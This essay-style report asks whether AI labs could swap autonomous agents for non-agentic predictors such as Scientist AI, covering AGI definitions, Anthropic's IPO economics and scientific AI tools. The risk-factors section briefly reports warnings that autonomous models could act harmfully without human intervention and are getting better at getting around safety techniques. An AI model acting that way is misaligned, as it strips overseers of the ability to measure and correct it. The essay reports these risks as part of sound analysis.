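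Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance, on a scale that runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A consultant does substantial work but only when a person asks, while an agent is fully autonomous. A system that judged drug candidates better than 99 per cent of chemists, and did as well in most other fields, could therefore be a virtuoso AGI while working only as a consultant. They argue that better performance makes more autonomy possible, but that people may still prefer less of it, including for safety. Their paper is research and doesn't bind Google, which also builds agents.

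### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft has come closer than any other large developer to rejecting open-ended autonomy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, set out plans for a new team he leads. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and said Microsoft would not build an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Its systems would mostly specialise in particular fields, with "real restrictions on autonomy". He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

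Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's experimental system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved at most about 20 per cent. A doctor could use such a system much as the chemists use a predictor, asking it for the most likely diagnosis and then deciding what to do.

But Suleyman also promised everyone an AI companion that would "get things done", which sounds a lot like an agent. Bengio's Scientist AI would be general and have no goals, while Suleyman's systems could pursue goals as long as they stayed within a field and under human control.

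The timing makes the essay look less like a retreat from the race. Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI as part of its partnership with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). A new agreement lifted that restriction on 28 October 2025, freeing Microsoft to build more powerful systems of its own. Nine days later, Suleyman published the essay, which promised limits on autonomy.

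Its products have not followed those limits closely. Later the same month, Microsoft introduced Agent 365, which businesses use to track their AI agents and control what they can access. This fits Suleyman's emphasis on human control, but it also helps customers run more agents. Under an April 2026 agreement, OpenAI's products normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also held a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI as of October 2025, so it can profit from highly autonomous systems even if Suleyman's team never builds one.

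Suleyman acknowledged that developers of less safe systems might move faster, and wrote that solving this would take coordination among companies and governments. His essay is therefore some evidence that a large company wants less autonomous AI, but weak evidence that the company will give up agents on its own.

### The automated researcher

OpenAI's plan to automate its own research depends on autonomy more directly than its definition of AGI does. According to the technology news site The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that AI would work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and do more advanced research by March 2028. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes the planned researcher as an agent-based system that could tackle large problems by itself. OpenAI called the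 project its "North Star" for the next few years.

OpenAI has since put more emphasis on people. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) still listed the automated researcher as a main goal, alongside faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone. They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with" its staff by March 2028.

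OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The phrase "under human direction" is important because people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

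In a follow-up with data to October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded by themselves on 35 per cent of tasks of that length, up from 13 per cent in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at launching them (35 per cent). A predictor could probably do some of the monitoring by estimating from the latest readings whether a run was going wrong, but someone would still have to supply the readings and act on the warning.

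The same report contains a rare estimate of how much a lab might lose by giving up agents. OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's computing power they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, what share of its staff. The median answers were 30 per cent and 40 per cent.

These are opinions about a hypothetical trade from people who use the tools every day, and OpenAI did not offer them a predictor as an alternative. Agents also make mistakes, and work that looks finished can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Still, the answers suggest that a lab's researchers would strongly resist replacing the agents they use, even if customers noticed no difference.

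OpenAI also wants automated researchers for safety reasons, since it hopes they will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that its progress reports don't mean the company intends to pursue it. Scientist AI is also meant to help with safety research, but it couldn't be the automated researcher that OpenAI has promised, because people would have to carry out each step.

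### When AGI was a contract term

Labs can usually change their definitions of AGI without legal consequences. The main exception was OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019. OpenAI licensed some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

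The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. Willison quotes a report that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not published this agreement, so the account comes from documents OpenAI gave investors.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap.

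| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board, reportedly subject to the profit test from 2023 | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | A panel that checked OpenAI's declaration | OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods |
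| Since April 2026 | Nobody | No payments or licences between the two companies |

These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue, for example, a verified declaration would have saved it $10 billion a year. Making its systems more autonomous would have helped OpenAI end these payments only if it helped OpenAI pass the test.

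The reported profit test, the one definition of AGI with a large sum attached to it, did not mention autonomy. A non-agentic predictor could have passed if drug companies paid enough to use it. The test might still have pushed OpenAI toward agents if they were the easiest way to earn $100 billion.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI also shows that a company can agree by contract not to pursue AGI, as Microsoft did until October 2025. The agreement reached that month lifted the restriction, but it limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it developed AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. The limit was probably set on computing power because that is much easier to check than autonomy.

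In April 2026, the Brazilian business magazine Exame concluded that without the clause, the term AGI would matter almost only as a narrative. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, seemed to agree five months later, during the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

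### From autonomy to prediction

Axios reported that Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Three days later, OpenAI announced its research intern, with the automated researcher still 18 months away. This sequence is odd under the Charter's definition of AGI, because a company with highly autonomous systems that outperformed people at most valuable work should not still be waiting for one that can do its research.

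Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article, points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A high score would have been more relevant to the Charter's definition than the mathematics and puzzle scores OpenAI published, though it would not have proved that Astra met that definition, because GDPval covers single tasks, not whole jobs.

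In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to compare models that is unrelated to autonomy. Pachocki suggested that labs use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, with lower scores being better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of the score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (a geometric average) given to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

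OpenAI then proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can get. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

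Bengio and colleagues have shown how to recover next-word prediction from a Predictor, so it could take the same test. The limit would then apply to Scientist AI as much as to an agent. Bengio wants systems that are intelligent but have no goals, while OpenAI wants to cap intelligence and let labs keep building goal-directed systems.

The safeguards could still give labs a reason to consider his design. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the models, and it says the standards should allow different technical approaches. If a Predictor were easier to monitor than an agent with the same score, its developer might be able to pass the threshold sooner. That advantage would matter only if the labs agreed on limits and kept to them.

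### Whether definitions shape what labs build

The best evidence that definitions drive choices is that OpenAI published its definition of AGI too early for it to have described products the company already sold. The definition appeared in the Charter in April 2018. In July 2019, according to Willison's history, OpenAI was still saying that building a product would mean changing its focus, and in January 2025 Altman was still predicting that the first agents might join the workforce. The automated researcher also began as a goal, and OpenAI then reorganised its research around it.

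The opposite view is that companies change their definitions to suit their business. The journalist Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, treats AGI as a guiding concept in AI companies' business models. OpenAI's record partly supports this view, because it used a profit test for AGI with Microsoft while keeping the Charter's wording for the public. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission without defining AGI and said OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions. The German technology site heise online read the new principles as focusing less on AGI and more on who holds power.

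Both views may be partly right, because the same belief could explain the definitions and the products. People who think that most of AI's value lies in doing work without supervision will define AGI that way and also build agents. The other companies are a better test, because their official wording leaves room for non-agentic systems. Google DeepMind's researchers separated capability from autonomy, Zuckerberg promised help with personal goals, and Suleyman promised to restrict autonomy, but their companies all build or sell agents.

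A mission statement is therefore unlikely to stop a lab from adopting Scientist AI if its commercial reasons for building agents disappear. OpenAI could quickly restore the old definition of AGI on its website. Its goal of building an automated researcher would be much harder to give up, because the project has a deadline, a large budget and staff who already rely on agents. Replacing that goal with a system that only proposes experiments would be a far stronger sign of a change in direction than a new definition of AGI.

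## What investors expect from automating work

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its filings for the initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, are the most detailed account yet of how a frontier developer expects to make money. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts options and other rights that can turn into shares. Trading opened at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion fully diluted, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

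Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, up 47 per cent from the previous quarter. That is an annual pace of about $68 billion, though this is only one quarter multiplied by four. The figures are more reliable than the run rates that companies leak to the press, because Anthropic is legally liable for false statements in its filing. OpenAI is harder to assess because outsiders have to rely on press reports and its own announcements until it publishes a filing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects its public offering next year.

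Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to the cost of renting computing power at short notice. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Almost $450 billion of that falls due by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), from the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth. That is more than $100 billion a year, well above current revenue.

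Under these contracts, Anthropic could train a Predictor instead of agents on the same hardware, but it would still have to earn far more than it does now.

### Wages instead of software budgets

An employer might pay an accountant $60,000 a year and spend a few hundred dollars on the accountant's software. A company that sells the software competes for the few hundred dollars, while a company that sells finished accounts competes for part of the $60,000. The Spanish technology site Xataka makes this point in *El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones*, saying that Microsoft's market was a fraction of what its users produced, while Anthropic's covers all of the worker's labor.

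Anthropic invites investors to think this way in its filing, which estimates that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. That is about a third of world output, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion. The other markets Anthropic cites are much smaller, including $302 billion for cybersecurity and $2 trillion for spending by pharmaceutical companies, according to Cabot Wealth.

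*See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, points out that the $40 trillion is an estimate of market opportunity, not a sales forecast. Two months before the filing, Anthropic was pitching investors a $30 trillion market, a figure analysts called as much marketing as maths, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*. The $40 trillion figure is therefore nearly useless for predicting revenue, but it shows which argument Anthropic expects to persuade investors.

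Some of those people seem to accept it. Gavin Ezekowitz, chief investment officer at BFA Global Investors, told Moran that the market may be entering a phase where "true value is measured in the outcomes" of all the computing power. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, was more critical in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, describing the offering as a request to "fund a race to more autonomous AI".

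Anthropic describes the near-term opportunity as making workers "meaningfully more productive", which a non-agentic predictor could also do. But according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), the company also wants to move beyond conversation to systems that carry out complex professional tasks independently. Anthropic credits part of its growth to products built for such tasks, including its programming agent, Claude Code.

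Agents' current share of the revenue is hard to establish. According to an investor page by Inter Capital, a weak source, Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total annualized revenue that quarter was about $19 billion, so Claude Code would have been roughly an eighth of it. Agents' share must be higher, since many customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models.

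The strongest evidence that agents can take over paid work comes from Anthropic itself. By August 2026, the agents its employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27 to 9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. An hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of a person's, though, and Anthropic published the figures while preparing to sell shares. The gains were also uneven, as code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December and May, while invoices processed per accounts employee rose only 1.4 times.

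### How much work Anthropic would have to sell

A company's share price gives a rough idea of how much revenue investors expect. Investors often value a mature company at a multiple of its yearly profit. At a multiple of 25, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to earn $60 billion a year. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it needs $240 billion in yearly revenue, about 3.5 times Anthropic's current pace.

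The margin and the multiple are assumptions, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

| Valuation | Profit margin | Earnings multiple | Revenue needed | Compared with current pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | 25% | 25 | $240 billion | 3.5 times |
| $1.5 trillion | 15% | 25 | $400 billion | 5.9 times |
| $1.5 trillion | 30% | 40 | $125 billion | 1.8 times |
| $2 trillion (opening price) | 25% | 25 | $320 billion | 4.7 times |

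Investors also want a return on their money. If they expect 10 per cent a year, the company must be worth about $2.4 trillion after five years, which raises the revenue needed in the first row to nearly $390 billion.

None of this is absurd given Anthropic's growth. At 47 per cent a quarter, its annualised revenue would reach $240 billion in less than a year, although the company warns that its growth may not continue.

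If customers pay a fifth of the value they get from AI, the $240 billion of revenue needed to justify one company's price requires $1.2 trillion of useful work, or 3 per cent of the $40 trillion. That is about 72 minutes of work a week for every knowledge worker in the world.

Cabot Wealth reports that the consulting firm Accenture has capped its spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee, though staff can exceed the cap by charging a specific budget. If 300 million professionals paid $29 a month for an AI that only gives answers, helping them without doing their jobs for them, the market would be worth about $104 billion a year. A lab that won a third of it would earn $35 billion a year, half of Anthropic's current revenue pace, and at the same margin and multiple it would be worth about $220 billion.

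That may undervalue a predictor, which could be worth far more to a drug company than to an office worker. Choosing the right compound can save years of failed trials, a benefit that minutes saved per week don't capture. If the same lab also earned 2 per cent of pharmaceutical companies' spending, another $40 billion, its revenue would total $75 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's today, and it would be worth about $470 billion.

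On these generous assumptions, a non-agentic lab could be one of the largest technology businesses in the world. But it would be worth less than a third of Anthropic's valuation at the offer price, and its revenue would not cover the computing bills Anthropic has already agreed to pay.

The $29 is the least certain number here. It reflects what one firm will spend on today's models, and a tool that people trusted more might sell for more. But competition would limit what any lab could charge for answers or for agents. Anthropic warns that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models, so a lab that sells agents to do an accountant's work may not collect much of the accountant's pay.

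### Doubts about what agents return

Anthropic chose the customer stories in its filing, so they should show its products at their best. Cabot Wealth found the stories impressive in software and the life sciences but weak elsewhere. PayPal's sales staff saved an average of 45 minutes a week. Lawyers using the legal software Legora recovered 4.3 non-billable hours a week, and staff at the International Rescue Committee recovered about 1.5 hours.

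The example that most favors Scientist AI comes from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, where the time to answer a question from real-world patient evidence fell from two months to five minutes. The company wanted an answer, and a person presumably decided what to do with it. A developer could sell the same service using a non-agentic system that handled the data as well, although the existing product may have run many steps of analysis on its own to produce the answer.

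Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* also reports that some organisations have pulled back from Claude Code because of usage costs. Forrester expects public shareholders to press for results and Anthropic to favour lower costs over new abilities in the near term. Moran reports that AI shares fell in the weeks before the offering, as investors worried about capital spending, weaker demand and the lack of returns.

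If agents keep disappointing, a lab would lose less by giving them up, but investors wouldn't necessarily move their money to Predictors. A customer who saves only 45 minutes a week with an AI that does some of the work would probably save even less with one that does none of it. Money for training any frontier model, including a Predictor, would also become scarcer. Disappointing agents would help Scientist AI mainly where customers find AI useful but don't trust it to act.

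Investors can tolerate years of losses when they expect a large eventual return. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 despite making a net loss every year since its founding in 2021. A company could in principle ask for the same patience to develop a non-agentic system, but it would be offering investors a smaller return. LawZero is a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so it cannot test whether investors would accept those terms.

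### Agents as a danger to shareholders

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 filing to risks, and it lists its agents as both a risk and a source of growth. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Because Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, including safety research, misaligned behaviour could also undermine that work. The company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

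These passages are weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than they look. The IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Warning investors also makes a company harder to sue.

Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Its shareholders would remain exposed to that risk even if Anthropic gave up agents.

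Investors with stakes in several labs have more reason to want all of them to hold back. In the earlier payoff example, an investor with equal stakes in both labs would want both to hold back once each paid for more than a tenth of the harm its agent caused. Google is in a similar position, since it competes with Anthropic and holds a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. But Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold nonvoting shares, and rivals that agreed through a common owner to withhold a product would attract the attention of competition authorities.

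Investors do not appear to have marked down Anthropic's shares for the dangers the company describes. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to weigh humanity's interests could lead some investors to discount the shares. The research firm PitchBook (2026) treated the company's governance as one of the biggest unknowns in the price. Anthropic then sold its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened 34 per cent higher. Buyers may think that a catastrophe is unlikely, or that the company won't give up much profit to prevent one. Avoiding the shares would also do little to protect them from a true catastrophe, which would ruin their other investments too.

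### Who could decide otherwise

Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power, despite the shareholder pressure that Bengio describes. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its official purpose of developing AI responsibly.

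The duty to balance these interests leaves directors to decide how much weight each one gets. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. A board would have a good legal defence whether it stopped selling agents because it thought them too dangerous or kept selling them because it thought a careful lab should stay at the frontier. Delaware law also lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balance, so the people who might suffer from an accident cannot use the duty to force a change. Even at an ordinary company, courts rarely overturn a business decision that informed directors make in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

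The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, and public shareholders cannot outvote either group.

The Trust looks unlikely to force a switch to non-agentic systems, though it formally could. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it could replace its four directors with people who would. In June, before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Directors appointed by the Trust have been a majority only since April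 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted in an online discussion, so the Trust has had little time to show what it would do.

The founders have the votes to resist investors, but they also have a lot to lose. Each holds 241 million to 245 million ordinary shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price and would lose about $14 billion if the valuation fell from $1.5 trillion to the $470 billion of the generous example.

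The company can also face financial pressure without any vote. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for its computing commitments, and employees who own shares could leave for a lab whose shares were rising.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace both the training and the deployment of AI systems for as long as safety required, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is broader than his promise to the Security Council, which concerned what the company releases. Mowshowitz, however, concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development by itself, and that its core plan is to have AI improve AI because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic could build agents under either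 account, though more slowly under Amodei's.

Anthropic has put some limits ahead of revenue. It disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It also refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic lost time or customers through these decisions, but they were about when to train a model and who could use its models for what. Neither moved Anthropic away from agents, and neither is known to have come from the Trust overruling management.

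A mission-driven body also controls OpenAI. Under an agreement the company reached with state attorneys general in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation oversees a public benefit corporation. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask to change the agreement if its structure made a share offering difficult. The nonprofit's board has used its power against management once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The board had the legal authority to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. A trust that tried to take agents away from researchers who rely on them would face the same problem.

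Meta has no such body, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes through a special class of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts Meta among the models for Anthropic's share structure. If Zuckerberg decided to stop building agents, the other shareholders could not outvote him. He has not done so, which suggests that Meta keeps building them for reasons other than shareholders' votes.

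## What AI companies sell to scientists, from protein prediction to autonomous researchers

Science should be the easiest market for a non-agentic system. Researchers often want an answer and expect to decide themselves how to use it, and a wrong answer can waste months of their work. If AI companies sell mostly agents even to scientists, non-agentic systems have little chance of displacing agents in offices, where customers want the work done for them.

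Some products are predictors, which return an estimate such as the shape of a protein, and others are assistants. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines assistants as systems that support research under close human direction, and reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also design experiments, carry them out and revise their theories, which makes them agents.

### Predictors that Google built unprompted

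Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known protein predictor. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, while a laboratory might need months to measure that shape. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out, so it learned from established facts and earned no reward for what people did with its answers. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules, including drugs. Google executives Kohli and Matias write in *Gemini for Science* that AlphaFold has helped more than 3 million researchers.

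Google Cloud's *Accelerate scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026) lists a newer predictor, AlphaGenome, as the company's milestone for 2026. AlphaGenome estimates how a change in a stretch of DNA affects gene activity.

Google built these systems without a legal mandate, which is evidence that labs will make some non-agentic tools voluntarily. But each system answers a narrow kind of question. AlphaFold cannot evaluate a clinical trial or judge between two theories of a disease, as Scientist AI would have to. Google also had no research agent in 2020 whose sales AlphaFold could hurt. AlphaFold is therefore a precedent for selling a separate non-agentic product, but it provides little evidence about whether a lab would replace its agents with one.

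Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that Hassabis also runs, uses AlphaFold and later models to design drugs for itself and for partners such as Novartis. pharmaphorum's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery AI* counts Isomorphic among OpenAI's rivals, along with NVIDIA, Amazon and Anthropic. This business earns money from molecules instead of subscriptions, but slowly. OpenAI says a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a target to American approval, and much of Anthropic's computing bill is due by 2030.

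### An agent that only proposes

Google's Co-Scientist is an agent whose output looks a lot like a predictor's. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes how several copies of the Gemini language model divide up the work. After a scientist states a goal in ordinary language, one copy drafts hypotheses from the literature, another reviews them, and a third runs a tournament in which pairs of hypotheses compete in simulated debates. The system rates the hypotheses with Elo scores, which rank chess players by whom they beat. A fourth copy then improves and combines the winners for the next round.

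*Quo Vadis?* (2026) classifies Co-Scientist as an agent because it carries out long tasks with some autonomy. But *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the software proposed the hypotheses and people tested them. The scientist receives ranked ideas and a plan for testing them, which is roughly what Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to provide.

The main laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat cancers they were not developed for. Oncologists chose five drugs from its top 30 suggestions for leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Some of these drugs already had evidence behind them, so Gottweis and colleagues next asked for candidates with no earlier evidence against the disease. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the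 cells.

KIRA6 halved the viability of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect in non-cancerous cells took 180. Gottweis and colleagues present this 18-fold gap as promising. But two of the other three leukaemia types took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 harmed non-cancerous cells at lower concentrations than it harmed those cancers. Experts filtered the list each time, so the success rates reflect their judgement as well as the software's performance.

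Gottweis and colleagues came close to testing the same task with and without agents. Experts ranked Co-Scientist's answers to 11 research problems against those of three ordinary models, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 expected if all four systems were equally good. It did better on Elo scores, but those come from its own tournament. Two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were competitive on Elo with much less computing. All of these models are old, and 11 problems are very few, but the result gives little reason to think that a scientist who wants ideas needs an elaborate agent.

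One action, web search, did help. When Gottweis and colleagues let the reviewing copy search, it stopped producing ideas that looked new but made no sense. Scientist AI could get the same benefit if ordinary software fetched background information for each question, as the scaffold does for the guardrail.

### What running code adds

Letting an AI act adds much more when a computer can check every attempt. In AlphaEvolve, another Google system, a Gemini model proposes changes to a program, the software runs and scores each version, and the best versions go back to the model as examples for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved DeepConsensus, which corrects errors in DNA sequencing, cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. The system also raised the rate at which another Google model could find workable solutions to electricity-grid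 problems from 14 to over 88 per cent.

DeepConsensus and the grid model are themselves predictors. The agent did the research that gave the sequencing company PacBio a more accurate predictor, and PacBio's customers never have to use the agent.

Requiring a person to approve each version would greatly slow this method, just as reviewing every code change slows the programmer in the earlier example. Google says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, work that had previously taken people months.

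Other researchers have tested which steps matter in similar systems. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested one version of the search that showed the model the best earlier programs without their scores, and another that showed it random earlier programs with their scores. The model improved by picking up patterns from good programs, while scores alone did not guide it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares an open-source system's full search with repeatedly giving a model the same starting prompt. On the standard puzzle of packing 32 circles into a square, only the full search beat AlphaEvolve's published result. In both cases, the gain came from running many programs and building on the ones that worked.

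Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the nonprofit research lab FutureHouse, applies the approach to scientific data. It works for up to 12 hours on a dataset and a broad goal. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, according to *Kosmos* (2025). Of the seven discoveries the paper presents, three matched findings that Kosmos had not seen and four were new. Collaborators said the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 they tested. This is a reason to let an agent continue without stopping to ask, though it rests on the opinions of people working with the developer.

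AI agents often fail to learn from the evidence they gather. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight fields. In 68 per cent of the records analysed, the agent ignored evidence it had gathered. It revised its hypothesis after a contrary result in only 26 per cent. The agents handled routine procedures well, but even the best scored below 60 per cent on the hardest versions of two tasks that required identifying an unknown, such as the ions in a sample.

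Current agents may do better than these figures, because the three models tested included GPT-4o, from 2024, and none was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures are also less reliable because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three, labelled the reasoning steps.

If agents continue to ignore evidence, Scientist AI will have a selling point, since it is designed to reweight every theory as evidence comes in. But customers may not notice the problem, because agents ignored evidence most often on the routine tasks they were good at, in 82 per cent of records.

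### Robots in the laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder test of autonomy than computer work because chemical reactions take materials and hours. In an OpenAI project with Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 worked with an automated laboratory for two months and tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Scientific American reported that the resulting recipe cost about 40 per cent less than one published by a Stanford group. The project compared GPT-5 and the robots with another team's recipe, so it is hard to tell how much a good chemist would have achieved with the same robots.

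A second project shows more clearly who did what. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI system that runs a robotic laboratory at the company Molecule.one. The goal was to improve an important type of reaction, with the method left open. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four of the highest-ranked to test. One suggested adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant, to a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen and usually wastes most of the starting material.

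Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. Average yield, the share of the starting material that becomes the desired product, rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. The share of reactions that yielded more than 30 per cent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 per cent. After the first round, the system proposed a more focused second one, in which a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, and 11 improved.

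A chemist running three reactions a day would need about 13 years of working days to run that many. Most of the speed therefore came from robots, which would be just as fast if a person chose the experiments. The project had only two rounds in three months, so if chemists had spent a whole week planning the second, it would have taken only about 8 per cent longer.

GPT-5.4's best contribution was the idea of using TEMPO, which surprised chemists. A good enough predictor might have produced the same idea by estimating which additives were likely to help, but nobody has tried this with the same robots and reaction. OpenAI's account also includes no group in which chemists directed the robots themselves. Until someone makes these comparisons, the project is good evidence for automated laboratories and AI-generated hypotheses, but weak evidence that the AI needs to direct the experiments.

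### Selling the predictor through the agent

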